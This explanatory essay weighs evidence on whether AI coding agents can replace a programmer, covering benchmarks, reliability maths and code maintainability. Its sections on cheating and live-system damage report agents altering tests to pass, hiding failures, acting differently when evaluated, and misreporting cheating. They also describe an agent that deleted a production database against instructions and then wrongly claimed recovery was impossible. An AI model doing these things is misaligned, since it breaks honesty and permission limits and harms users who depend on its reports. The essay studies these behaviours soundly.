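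In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tested six models on real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capability.

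Epoch had published a similar test of slightly older models in October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). The test used five categories of tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch graded the results against rubrics, lists of requirements it would also apply to a person's work. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, both 65 percent.

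A score of 65 percent doesn't mean a model can do 65 percent of the job. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back each piece of work if a person had submitted it. The requirements the models met may also have been the easier ones. If an agent's new overtime module met 13 of 20 requirements, the payroll company couldn't use it to pay 65 percent of its clients' workers. Somebody would first have to find and fix the seven faults, and finding them might take longer than fixing them.

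Some of the mistakes would have been hard for a non-specialist to notice. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1's mistake was easier to see. It was given many examples of Epoch's house style but produced a cluttered chart, whereas a human designer made a simple one.

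The October test is weaker evidence against replacing programmers than its scores make it seem, for two reasons. Models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, including coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones, so programming may be easier for them than Epoch's average task. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt and staff had started to automate that step. When evaluators remove tasks that models can do, the models' failure on the rest is partly a result of that selection. The test shows that models can't yet do some of Epoch's work alone, but not how much of the working week that work takes up.

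Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch, had earlier tried to automate his own tasks, and the models failed all of them. He forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. The chart-making example suggests that staff might hand over one task at a time while their jobs remain.

### Paid freelance projects

Epoch's staff both set the work and judged it. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) avoids that problem by using real projects that outside clients had paid freelance professionals to do. An agent gets the same assignment, and evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The score, called the automation rate, is the percentage of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

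The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index appeared in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports scores of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21 percent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The index contains 240 projects, so the best result rose from six projects to about 99 in a little over a year. Chance alone could move Fable 5.2's score by about six points in either direction in a sample this size, much less than the improvement of about 39 points.

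This is the strongest evidence so far that models can finish paid work without help. Matching the professional's own delivery is a demanding standard, because a client might well accept slightly worse work for a fraction of the price. The 2.5 percent figure describes a generation of models that customers no longer need to use, so it doesn't show that current agents can't do freelance work.

Most of the index's projects, however, are outside software, in fields such as architecture, product design and video animation. They come from 23 domains, with about ten projects in each on average. A model's overall score could therefore rise because it got better at drawing and video, even if it got no better at maintaining payroll software, and a model that is excellent at programming could still score low. We would need a separate score for the software projects to know how many of them a model can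 complete, but there are too few for that score to be precise.

An overall score of 41.3 percent also means that the agent fell short of the professional on almost three projects in five. In 2025 most failures were easy to notice. According to a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article, 45.6 percent of the failures were work below professional standard, and another 35.7 percent were incomplete or malformed. A client can return an incomplete file without being an expert. If the remaining failures of newer agents are less visible, a client would need more skill to catch them, even though there are fewer.

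Freelance projects suit this kind of test because the client has already decided what to buy and written it down. The payroll company might give a contractor a similar job, such as building a new report for the benefits manager with the columns already specified. But the contractor leaves after delivering the report, so these projects don't test the work that falls to Dana afterward, such as explaining in March why one of the columns is empty.

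### Why are horizons so much shorter inside AI companies?

Some of the companies that build the models have started to publish results from the work they give agents every day. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026), an author and investor, argues that these results discredit the benchmark horizons. He compares horizons derived from METR's data with internal results from OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80 percent, the benchmark-based horizons for the same models were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google.

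Naam also compares the companies' internal horizons with an estimate for the best models on 1 September. The estimate puts those models' 80 percent horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Faisal, reporting on Naam's essay, also gives nine minutes for Google but an adjusted 16 for OpenAI, which would lower OpenAI's ratio to about 100.

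According to Newsroom America, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) also reported a gap, with the company's models doing worse on tasks that employees assign them than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original collection. People disagree about how to interpret this gap, and its size depends heavily on how one measures it.

The 26.7 hours is converted from scores on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one number for each model, rather than measured by METR. The conversion allows estimates for models that METR has not timed, but any error in METR's horizons carries over. The estimated horizons for the models whose everyday performance was measured are also only about a quarter as long as the one for the best models of 1 September. The ratios above 100 therefore partly compare one model's benchmark performance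 with another's everyday performance, so 33 and 41 are the fairer figures.

Even those gaps may depend heavily on the choice of an 80 percent success rate. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, argues that METR's 80 percent horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty and the hard ones lower the true horizon more than the easy ones raise it. If that is right and the error carries over fully to Naam's estimates, the gaps of 33 and 41 would shrink to about three and four.

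OpenAI's internal results also look stronger at a lower success rate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the company's agents finish 46 percent of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, which suggests a 50 percent horizon of around two hours. METR's horizon of a working week would be about 20 times longer, assuming it is also a 50 percent horizon. That gap is still large, but saying that the agents finish two-hour tasks half the time leaves a very different impression from saying that the same agents finish 12-minute tasks four times in five.

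Naam's essay lists three objections from critics, one of which is that some tasks may be impossible. Researchers try things that turn out not to work, and a task that no one could have completed still counts as a failure for the agent. If one delegated task in ten is impossible, the agent has to complete 89 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. If one in five is impossible, it has to complete all the others. A few impossible tasks can therefore shrink an 80 percent horizon to minutes, even though they reveal little about the agent's skill. METR avoids this problem by using tasks with clear success criteria, which makes its results cleaner but less representative of real work. Dana's clients also sometimes ask for impossible things, and recognising those requests is part of Dana's job.

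Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, whose data Naam used because Anthropic had not released comparable figures. The evidence is mixed. Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra on the Remote Labor Index, but the best models of Anthropic and OpenAI tied at 65 percent in Epoch's October test, and no company's model passed in November. The remaining objection is that the Epoch index may not be the best measure to convert from, but that would affect the size of the ratios more than whether there is a gap.

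Even a perfect conversion would not make the figures fully comparable, because METR times people who are new to a task, whereas the times in OpenAI's data appear to be for researchers who know the company's code and projects. Suppose a newcomer needs an hour for something that an insider does in 12 minutes. An agent that completes it 80 percent of the time would have a horizon of one hour by METR's method and 12 minutes by OpenAI's. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the difference between Dana and a contractor rather than a failure of the agent. The insider's time is still more relevant to an employer who wants to replace Dana.

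The short internal horizons are also compatible with OpenAI's own claims. In September, in another report, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can finish some tasks of that length and still fail one in five 15-minute tasks, because a task's difficulty depends on more than its length. For example, the answer to a quick question about why two results disagree may depend on a conversation the agent never saw.

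Judging from these figures, agents almost certainly do worse on employees' everyday requests than their benchmark horizons suggest, but it is unsettled whether they do a few times worse or a hundred times worse. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, and Faisal reports that the gap has roughly tripled since June. Five months of data from one company is too little to establish a trend. If the slower growth continued, however, replacement would come much later than a forecast based on METR's doubling time predicts.

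### What the tests leave out of a job

All these tests start after someone has decided what needs doing, but they differ in how much of the rest of the job they include.

| Work tested | Who chose it | Colleagues and context | Existing code | After delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | METR | Written instructions, no history | Whatever comes with the task | Scoring ends the task |
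| Epoch's staff tasks | Epoch's staff | The model gathers context itself | Plays a small part in design and planning | Staff grade the result |
| Remote Labor Index | A paying client | The project's materials | Little, as most projects are outside software | Evaluators judge the result |
| OpenAI's delegated tasks | OpenAI's researchers | Researchers can explain and correct | Presumably OpenAI's own | Researchers decide what to do with the result |

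The tests most consistently leave out choosing what work to do. Even OpenAI, which has a strong incentive to automate its own research, wrote in September that people still set its priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system. METR's evaluation-design task comes closest to testing such choices, because the model has to decide what is worth measuring, and it is also the task on which the models did badly. The payroll manager could make some of these choices, but can't request a repair for a failure nobody has noticed.

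Leaving colleagues out can make the tests too easy or too hard for a model. With a written specification, the agent doesn't have to work out with colleagues what a word like "eligible" means. But it also can't ask for help when it is unsure, as an employee could. Epoch's model that cut off 22 percent of its experimental runs might have avoided the error if a colleague had looked at the first few results. An employer who wants to know whether the manager could provide that help would need to record how often the agent asked, what it asked, and whether the answer required a programmer.

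METR's self-contained tasks leave out most of what makes Dana faster than a contractor on an old codebase. Dana knows that one client's pension file has a strange format because of a merger years ago, and that a formula which looks redundant must stay. An agent can read all the code in minutes, perhaps more of it than Dana ever has, but it can't learn the reasons for these choices from the code if nobody wrote them down.

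None of the four includes responsibility for the work after delivery, although OpenAI's researchers presumably find out eventually if an agent's result was wrong. A mistake in a test lowers a score, but a rounding error at the payroll company in December may go unnoticed until February, when a client's employee compares two tax forms. Somebody then has to work out which other payslips are wrong, correct them and tell the clients.

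## How reliable would a model have to be to work without a programmer?

METR usually reports its horizons at success rates of 50 or 80 percent. An agent that succeeds that often can save a programmer a lot of work, provided the programmer checks the results. Suppose the payroll company has 1,000 programming tasks a year that would each take Luis an hour, and an agent gets 80 percent of them right. If Luis needs ten minutes to check each result and an hour to redo each of the 200 failures, he would spend about 367 hours on the year's work instead of 1,000.

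If nobody checks its work, the same agent delivers 200 wrong results a year, or about four a week. Even with a 99 percent success rate, it would fail an average of ten of its 1,000 tasks a year. If the tasks are independent, its chance of getting through a year without a failure is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 percent.

| Success rate | Expected failures in 1,000 tasks | Chance of no failures |
|---|---|---|
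| 80% | 200 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% |

A good reviewer can make up for a fairly unreliable agent. If Luis catches 95 percent of the failures, ten errors a year get past him from the agent with the 80 percent success rate, as many as a 99 percent agent would make without a reviewer. The payroll manager could do some of this checking. In a trial run before payday, she would probably notice that one client's wages had doubled, but not that a pension deduction was a few cents too low. The success rate an agent needs therefore depends partly on which mistakes a non-programmer can see.

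An average success rate also doesn't show whether the agent repeats the same mistake, whether it reports its failures, or how much damage those failures do.

### Mistakes that repeat

Real failures are unlikely to be independent. A frozen model that misinterprets "eligible" in one client's pension file will probably do the same in the next client's. Suppose the 1,000 tasks are of 20 kinds, with 50 tasks of each, and each kind has a 1 percent chance of being one the agent always gets wrong; otherwise the agent always gets it right. The expected number of failures is still ten. But the chance of a perfect year is now 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent, and if the year isn't perfect, at least 50 tasks go wrong. A perfect first year would therefore be weaker evidence of reliability than it looks, especially if the second year brought new kinds of task.

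*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently models answer questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions come in groups of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times. The best five models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. The paper also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 85.8 percent on this measure.

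GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8 percent on a single try and 92.4 percent on the stricter measure. Most of its failures were on a few questions that it repeatedly got wrong. If the failures had been independent, it would have got all 16 answers right only about 70 percent of the time. Given four tries at each question, it found the right answer at least once for 97.9 percent of them, barely more than with one try. Other models failed less consistently. On average, about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

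Having a second model check the first may help less than expected, because different models often fail on the same question. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and were good at counting objects, which models often got wrong. A human reviewer may therefore notice mistakes that another model would miss.

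These results are weak evidence about programming because Kelly and colleagues kept questions that at least one model had failed and didn't let the models use tools. They also traced 73 percent of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3 percent on mathematical and algorithmic questions by the stricter measure.

METR's software tasks show a similar pattern. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a finding that 83 percent of METR's sets of repeated runs were either all successes or all failures. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60 percent. The paper also cites an analysis in which the 50 percent horizon became 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter when an agent had to succeed in all four of four runs. A 40-hour horizon would shrink to about 17 hours.

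Agents can repair some of their own mistakes by testing their work. If an agent gets 90 percent of tasks right at first, then finds and repairs nine in ten of its failures through testing, its final success rate is 99 percent. But agents often write the tests themselves, and an agent that has misread the overtime rule may write a test that confirms the wrong formula. Such tests are therefore more likely to catch crashes and slips than misunderstandings.

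### The constant-hazard model

Long tasks give an agent more opportunities to go wrong. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of this. The agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, counted in the time a person would need. In statistics, this chance is called the hazard. A constant hazard gives each agent a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If h is the agent's 50 percent horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

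p = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50 percent chance of getting through Monday's work has only a 25 percent chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Rearranging the formula gives the longest task that the agent can do at a required success rate:

t = h × ln p / ln 0.5

An agent that completes 100-hour tasks 50 percent of the time could complete tasks of about 32 hours 80 percent of the time, but it could reach 99 percent reliability only on tasks of about an hour and a half.

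Ord found that this model fitted METR's original data roughly as well as METR's own curve, which has two parameters instead of one. It predicts that an agent's 80 percent horizon will be 32 percent as long as its 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in those data, the measured figure was 25 percent. The model fitted the data on people less well. They succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would imply a success rate of about 6 percent at 12 hours, but their rate was above 20 percent. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data might combine people of different abilities.

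In February 2026, Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard after all. Gus Hamilton had tried a more flexible curve, p = 2^(−(t/h)ᶜ), in which the hazard is constant when c equals 1 and falls as the task goes on when c is below 1. He estimated c at around 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for people. Agents therefore do better than the constant-hazard model predicts on tasks longer than their 50 percent horizon and worse on shorter ones, which are the tasks an employer who needs high reliability would give them.

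| Required success rate | Longest task with a constant hazard | Longest task with c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| 80% | 32 hours | 15 hours |
| 90% | 15 hours | 4.3 hours |
| 99% | 1.5 hours | 5 minutes |

For a current model with a 50 percent horizon of about 40 hours, the 99 percent horizon would be 35 minutes if the hazard is constant, but two minutes if it falls over time with c = 0.6. Many of Dana's tasks probably take between two and 35 minutes. METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and, according to Ord, gives a 99 percent horizon 20 times as long. Ord therefore calls horizons at this level "deeply uncertain".

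The hazard may also fall because the tasks are a mix of easy and hard ones. Suppose half of the tasks are hard and have a 50 percent risk of failure in each hour, while the other half are easy and have a 1 percent risk. About a quarter of the attempts fail in the first hour. Most of the remaining attempts are at easy tasks, so only about 17 percent of them fail in the second hour, even though neither kind of task has become less risky. Zhao proves that METR's type of curve can't rule out a hazard that stays constant, or even rises, within each task.

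In Zhao's model, if the hazard within each task were constant, requiring success in all four of four runs would divide the 50 percent horizon by four. The measured horizon fell by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4, which suggests that the hazard rises during a task. However, this inference assumes that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps on their own, which wasn't true in Zhao's experiments. When Zhao asked two open models for twice as many steps of an artificial task, they made more mistakes on the steps that both versions shared. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the effect.

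An agent's record on small changes may therefore overstate how well it would do the same work as part of a large change. The payroll company could ask for one small change at a time, but it would usually need a programmer to decide where to divide the work.

### Cheating and unreported failures

An agent can also appear to succeed by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. If the payroll company asks for a change that passes all the tests, the agent could alter the tests. The AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it measures the share of runs in which agents cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. In one example, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without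 filing a report.

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent, so the choice of model matters a great deal. A rate of 0.8 percent would mean eight instances of cheating in 1,000 tasks, though the payroll company's tasks may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than scenarios designed to measure it.

Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the security firm Dreadnode gave 22 models a set of hacking challenges. On average, the models passed 41.5 percent of the time, but only 26.1 percent of the time without cheating. The strictest warning lowered the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Any success rate that nobody has checked for cheating may therefore be too high.

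Failures can also come in groups because cheating can spread between agents that work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, when agents had no teammates' work to see, 33 percent cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent did. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 percent still cheated. A company that replaced a programmer with several agents and an AI reviewer could not assume that the reviewer would contain the cheating.

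Failures do less harm when the agent reports them. Suppose one agent fails at 5 percent of 1,000 tasks and reports every failure, while another fails at 1 percent of the same tasks and reports none. The payroll manager would have 50 known problems with the first agent and ten unknown ones with the second. The first agent may be safer, although the company would need somebody to deal with the 50 problems.

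In November 2026, OpenAI tested whether its models report obstacles to their work, such as a missing file. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes two tests in which the new models failed to do so more often than GPT-6 Astra did, even though GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. Additional instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising evaluations, according to an OpenAI summary quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), so it may behave better in tests than at work.

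Asking an agent afterwards whether it cheated is not a reliable check either. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models didn't consistently acknowledge attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, but the payroll manager would still get a misleading answer.

### When agents damage live systems

A success rate counts a misspelled heading and a deleted database as one failure each. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. An LLM rated about 79 percent of them as negligible or minor, 17.1 percent as significant and 3.4 percent as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are probably more likely to post about dramatic failures. We also can't calculate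 a failure rate from them without knowing how much work agents did successfully.

Two well-known incidents show how the worst failures happen. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. The agent then said a rollback couldn't restore the data, but Lemkin tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones.

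In February 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs the data-course site DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code to set up another website on Amazon's cloud service. His new computer lacked the file that recorded which cloud systems already existed, so the agent created duplicates. During the clean-up, the agent loaded an old copy of the file and ran a command that deleted the systems listed in it, including the live course database, which held two and a half years of students' work. The database's automatic backups were lost too. Amazon's support staff restored the data about a day later.

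In both cases, tighter permissions could have prevented the deletion. Such limits work even when no programmer is watching, but someone has to set them up correctly. Recovery also depended on a person who knew what to try or whom to ask. If Dana's replacement told the payroll manager that the wage records were gone for good, the manager might believe it.

### The standard is a programmer's record

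Programmers delete databases too. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts code, deleted data from the wrong server while trying to fix a fault. Several backup methods weren't working, and GitLab permanently lost about six hours of data. The incidents with agents therefore don't show that agents are more dangerous than people. To compare the two, we would need to know how many such accidents each causes per task.

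DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software teams, reported in 2024 that its top-performing group had to repair or reverse about 5 percent of releases, compared with about 40 percent for the lowest-performing group. These figures are for releases rather than single tasks, and some of the programmers already used AI. But they suggest that, for ordinary errors, an employer who demanded 99.9 percent reliability from an agent might be asking for more than programmers deliver.

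People also make mistakes on easy questions. In Kelly and colleagues' study, individual people answered 90.8 percent of their questions correctly, even though the researchers kept only questions that at least three of four people could solve. The best models scored higher on a single try. Neither the people nor the models used tools, but nobody tested whether the same person would answer correctly every time.

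Dana's own record determines the success rate the agent needs. Let N be the number of tasks a year, d the share of the agent's failures that the remaining checks catch and somebody other than a programmer can put right, and E the number of errors that got past Dana in a typical year. To do as well as Dana, the agent needs a success rate of at least

1 − E / (N(1 − d))

Suppose Dana handled 1,000 tasks a year and let four errors through. To match that with no checks, the agent needs a success rate of 99.6 percent. If the payroll manager's trial runs catch half of its failures, it needs 99.2 percent, and if they catch nine in ten, 96 percent is enough. This treats all errors as equally bad. If the agent's errors are more serious than Dana's, the company should compare the total harm, since losing one database could do more damage than years of wrong payslips.

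An agent would have to complete about 750 independent tasks in a row for the company to be 95 percent confident that its true success rate is at least 99.6 percent. Even a perfect score on the 228 tasks in METR's January collection would only establish a success rate of at least about 98.7 percent at that level of confidence.

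## Can a model keep a programming job going for years?

After five years of looking after the same software, a programmer is usually much better at it than in the first month. Dana knows which clients send their hours late and which report broke the last time somebody changed a date format. A frozen model starts its thousandth task at the payroll company with the same weights as its first. Anything it has learned since then has to be in its context (the text it can read while it works) or in stored notes. A success rate on separate tasks doesn't show whether an agent can learn a job this way, or whether the software will still be workable after the agent has changed it hundreds of times.

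### Learning on the job

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) argued that models can't replace employees because they don't learn as employees do. After spending more than a hundred hours building LLM tools for the podcast, Patel rated the models five out of ten at jobs like tidying transcripts and picking out clips. A new human editor might do no better in the first week, but would notice small things, work out what went wrong and improve, whereas an LLM's user can only rewrite its instructions. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next beginner. Patel thought that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

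Models do learn within a session. Patel found that an LLM's suggestions for an essay became good after it had seen a few rewritten paragraphs, but the model lost what it had learned when the session ended. Coding agents such as Claude Code handle long sessions by compressing them into a summary. Patel expected such summaries to work poorly outside software engineering, which is "very text-based", so programming is an exception to the argument. It is only a partial one, because Claude Code would often undo an optimisation that Patel and the agent had worked hard to find if the summary left out the reason for it. An agent could remove one of Dana's odd-looking formulas in the same way.

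People who build models disagree about how serious the problem is. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic was more optimistic. An essay in the newsletter Interconnects replies that developers only need to keep scaling their systems to get something indistinguishable from human learning.

One way to help a model keep a programming job for years is to let it read more at once. Some models can take in about a million tokens (words or parts of words), which is enough for a great deal of code. But if each of Dana's 1,000 tasks a year produced 20,000 tokens of messages, commands and results, a year's work would total 20 million tokens. The agent would have to leave most of that out and look up the relevant parts when it needed them.

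That means keeping notes. *How we teach AI models* explains that conversations don't update a model, so its users have to write down what it should remember, typically as rules or skills. The payroll manager and the agent could each write some of these notes. Unlike Dana's memory, the notes would still be there after Dana left.

Notes can fail too. An agent may not record something because it doesn't know that it will matter, may fail to find the note later, or may bring up a note where it doesn't belong. *When Memories Get Good* describes this last fault as common in earlier models and still present in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. The essay predicts that better memory and better use of long contexts will make this kind of learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027, without any theoretical breakthrough. Even a model that uses its notes well can follow one that is out of date, such as a rule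 to leave a client's formula alone after the client has changed its pension scheme.

Retraining would put the lessons into the weights. Mowshowitz's reply to Patel, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, suggests combining memory with LoRAs, small sets of extra weights a user can train for a particular purpose, and periodically retraining the whole system. Mowshowitz doesn't expect this to change a model radically, but thinks it could teach the sort of preferences Patel wanted a model to learn. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that recent research may have brought continual learning in the weights closer than people assume. But models generally need many examples to learn what Dana at the payroll company learned from one angry phone call. Somebody would also have to choose the examples and check that the retrained model hadn't become worse at something else.

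These replies make it plausible that notes and retraining will narrow the gap, but they don't show that current memory systems have closed it, because they rest mostly on their writers' experience and on expected trends. Patel hasn't dropped the objection. In 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. That December, on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, Patel predicted that in 2026 companies would release something they called continual learning, but that the human-level version might take another five to ten years. In November 2026 Patel expected much faster progress than before, but still held that models are less productive at work because they lack basic learning abilities.

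In programming, a good set of automated tests can make up for some of what an agent forgets. If Dana writes a test that fails whenever the odd-looking formula is missing, the agent can run the test instead of having to remember why the formula is there. This works for rules somebody has already thought of, but it wouldn't help the agent recognise a strange total that no test covers.

### What happens when the vendor replaces the model?

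A company that uses an agent for two years will probably be using a different model by the end. The vendor usually runs the model on its own computers and decides when to stop offering it. New versions also arrive quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus went from version 4.5 to 4.7 within half a year, and customers can now use Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

This makes it hard to establish that any one version is good enough. At 1,000 tasks a year, the payroll company would need nine months to see about 750 successes in a row, enough to establish a 99.6 percent success rate. If the vendor replaced the model every six months, the company would never finish checking one version before the next replaced it.

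The replacement will usually be better on average. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on long sequences of changes, and newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same provider. But the replacement may not be better at a particular company. It might take literally a note that the old model had sensibly ignored, and the payroll manager could discover this only from its work. Unless the notes are good, the new model also starts work without a handover from the old one.

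The company could avoid all this by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep. It would then have a frozen model for as long as it had computers to run it on and somebody to look after them.

A two-year trial of a vendor's model would therefore usually be a test of an updated product, which is the looser meaning of "current".

### Do agents keep old features working?

The agent also has to deal with the effects of its own earlier changes. Chen and colleagues studied this by having agents redo part of a real project's history. They selected 100 stretches of development from 68 Python projects, averaging 233 days and 71 consecutive changes each. The agents start with the code from the beginning of a stretch and try to make it pass all the tests that the code from the end passes. In each round, an architect agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements,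 then a programmer agent edits the code. They have up to 20 rounds, each starting with the code from the previous round.

The score for each round is the share of the gap that the agents have closed. If the original code passes n₀ tests, the later version passes n₁ and the agents' code passes n, the score is

(n − n₀) / (n₁ − n₀)

Going from 80 passing tests to 90, when the target is 100, gives a score of 0.5. If the agents end up below n₀, the score is negative and the formula divides by n₀ instead. The overall result is a weighted average in which round i has weight γⁱ. When γ is above 1, later rounds count for more, which penalises shortcuts that cause trouble later. Suppose one pair of agents scores 0.6 and then 0.4, while another scores 0.2 and then 0.7. The first pair has the higher plain average, 0.50 against 0.45, but with γ = 2 the second pair scores higher, 0.53 against 0.47.

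Most of the 20 models fully solved fewer than half of the tasks. Most also made a previously passing test fail at some point in more than three quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both versions of Claude Opus, avoided this in more than half of their tasks.

Those figures probably make agents look worse than they are in ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues didn't allow the agents to run any tests. The architect saw which tests were failing at the start of a round, but the programmer couldn't check an edit before handing it in. Dana would also break more things if unable to test edits first. There was also little sign that breakages became more common as the work went on. They did for 12 of the 20 models, which is close to what chance would produce.

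*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives agents more freedom to make poor design choices. They start with an empty folder and build a program in three to eight steps, without knowing what the later steps will be. In one of the 36 problems, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. It then has to add support for JavaScript and C++, searches based on the structure of the code, automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that wrote its first version for Python alone will have a lot to rewrite. The agent sees a description of what the program should do but never the tests.

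None of the 15 models completed a whole problem with every test passing. GPT 5.5 did best, passing every test at 29 of the 196 steps (14.8 percent). This is a harsh standard, because one mistake in an early step can make every later step fail. If we count only the tests for the current step, GPT 5.5's pass rate rises to 28.1 percent. It was 66.8 percent on the tests of the main features, which the description states or shows, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher on those. The agents mostly built programs that worked in ordinary cases and failed in some others.

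Across the models, the share of steps at which all the main features worked fell from 64.6 percent at the start of a problem to 35.5 percent at the end. Orlanski and colleagues also cite a test with 98 linked milestones in which pass rates fell from 80 to 38 percent. Pass rates may have fallen because the agents had to build on their own flawed code, or because later steps were harder. To tell which, we need to know how the same agent would have done at the same step if somebody else had written the earlier code.

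### Is agents' code harder to build on?

There is good evidence that agents' code looks worse than people's. Orlanski and colleagues measured what they call structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions, which are named pieces of the program that each do one job. They gave each function a mass equal to the number of independent paths through it times the square root of its number of lines, and counted a function as highly complex if it had more than ten paths. Suppose a payroll program has one overtime function with 20 paths and 100 lines, and ten small functions with four paths and 25 lines each. The overtime function has a mass of 200 and the others have 20 each, so the program's erosion is 200/400, or 50 percent.

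Erosion averaged 68 percent in the agents' programs, compared with 34 percent in 473 Python projects written mainly by people. Redundant or duplicated lines made up 44 percent of the agents' code and 19 percent of the human projects' code. Erosion rose over time in 77 percent of the agents' programs and 53 percent of the human projects. The main function of one program by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps, partly because the agent wrote separate, nearly identical code for each of seven options.

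The comparison isn't quite fair, because it sets small programs built from scratch in a few large steps against established projects. The results also depended on the instructions. When the researchers told GPT 5.5 to avoid common kinds of bloat, its average erosion fell from 49 to 21 percent, but the share of steps at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 percent. For most models, quality still declined from one step to the next.

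Chen and colleagues found a similar contrast between the code's style and its structure. On tasks they solved, 15 of the 20 models followed formatting and naming conventions better than the human programmers had, but all 20 scored worse than the programmers on a maintainability index that accounts for the code's complexity.

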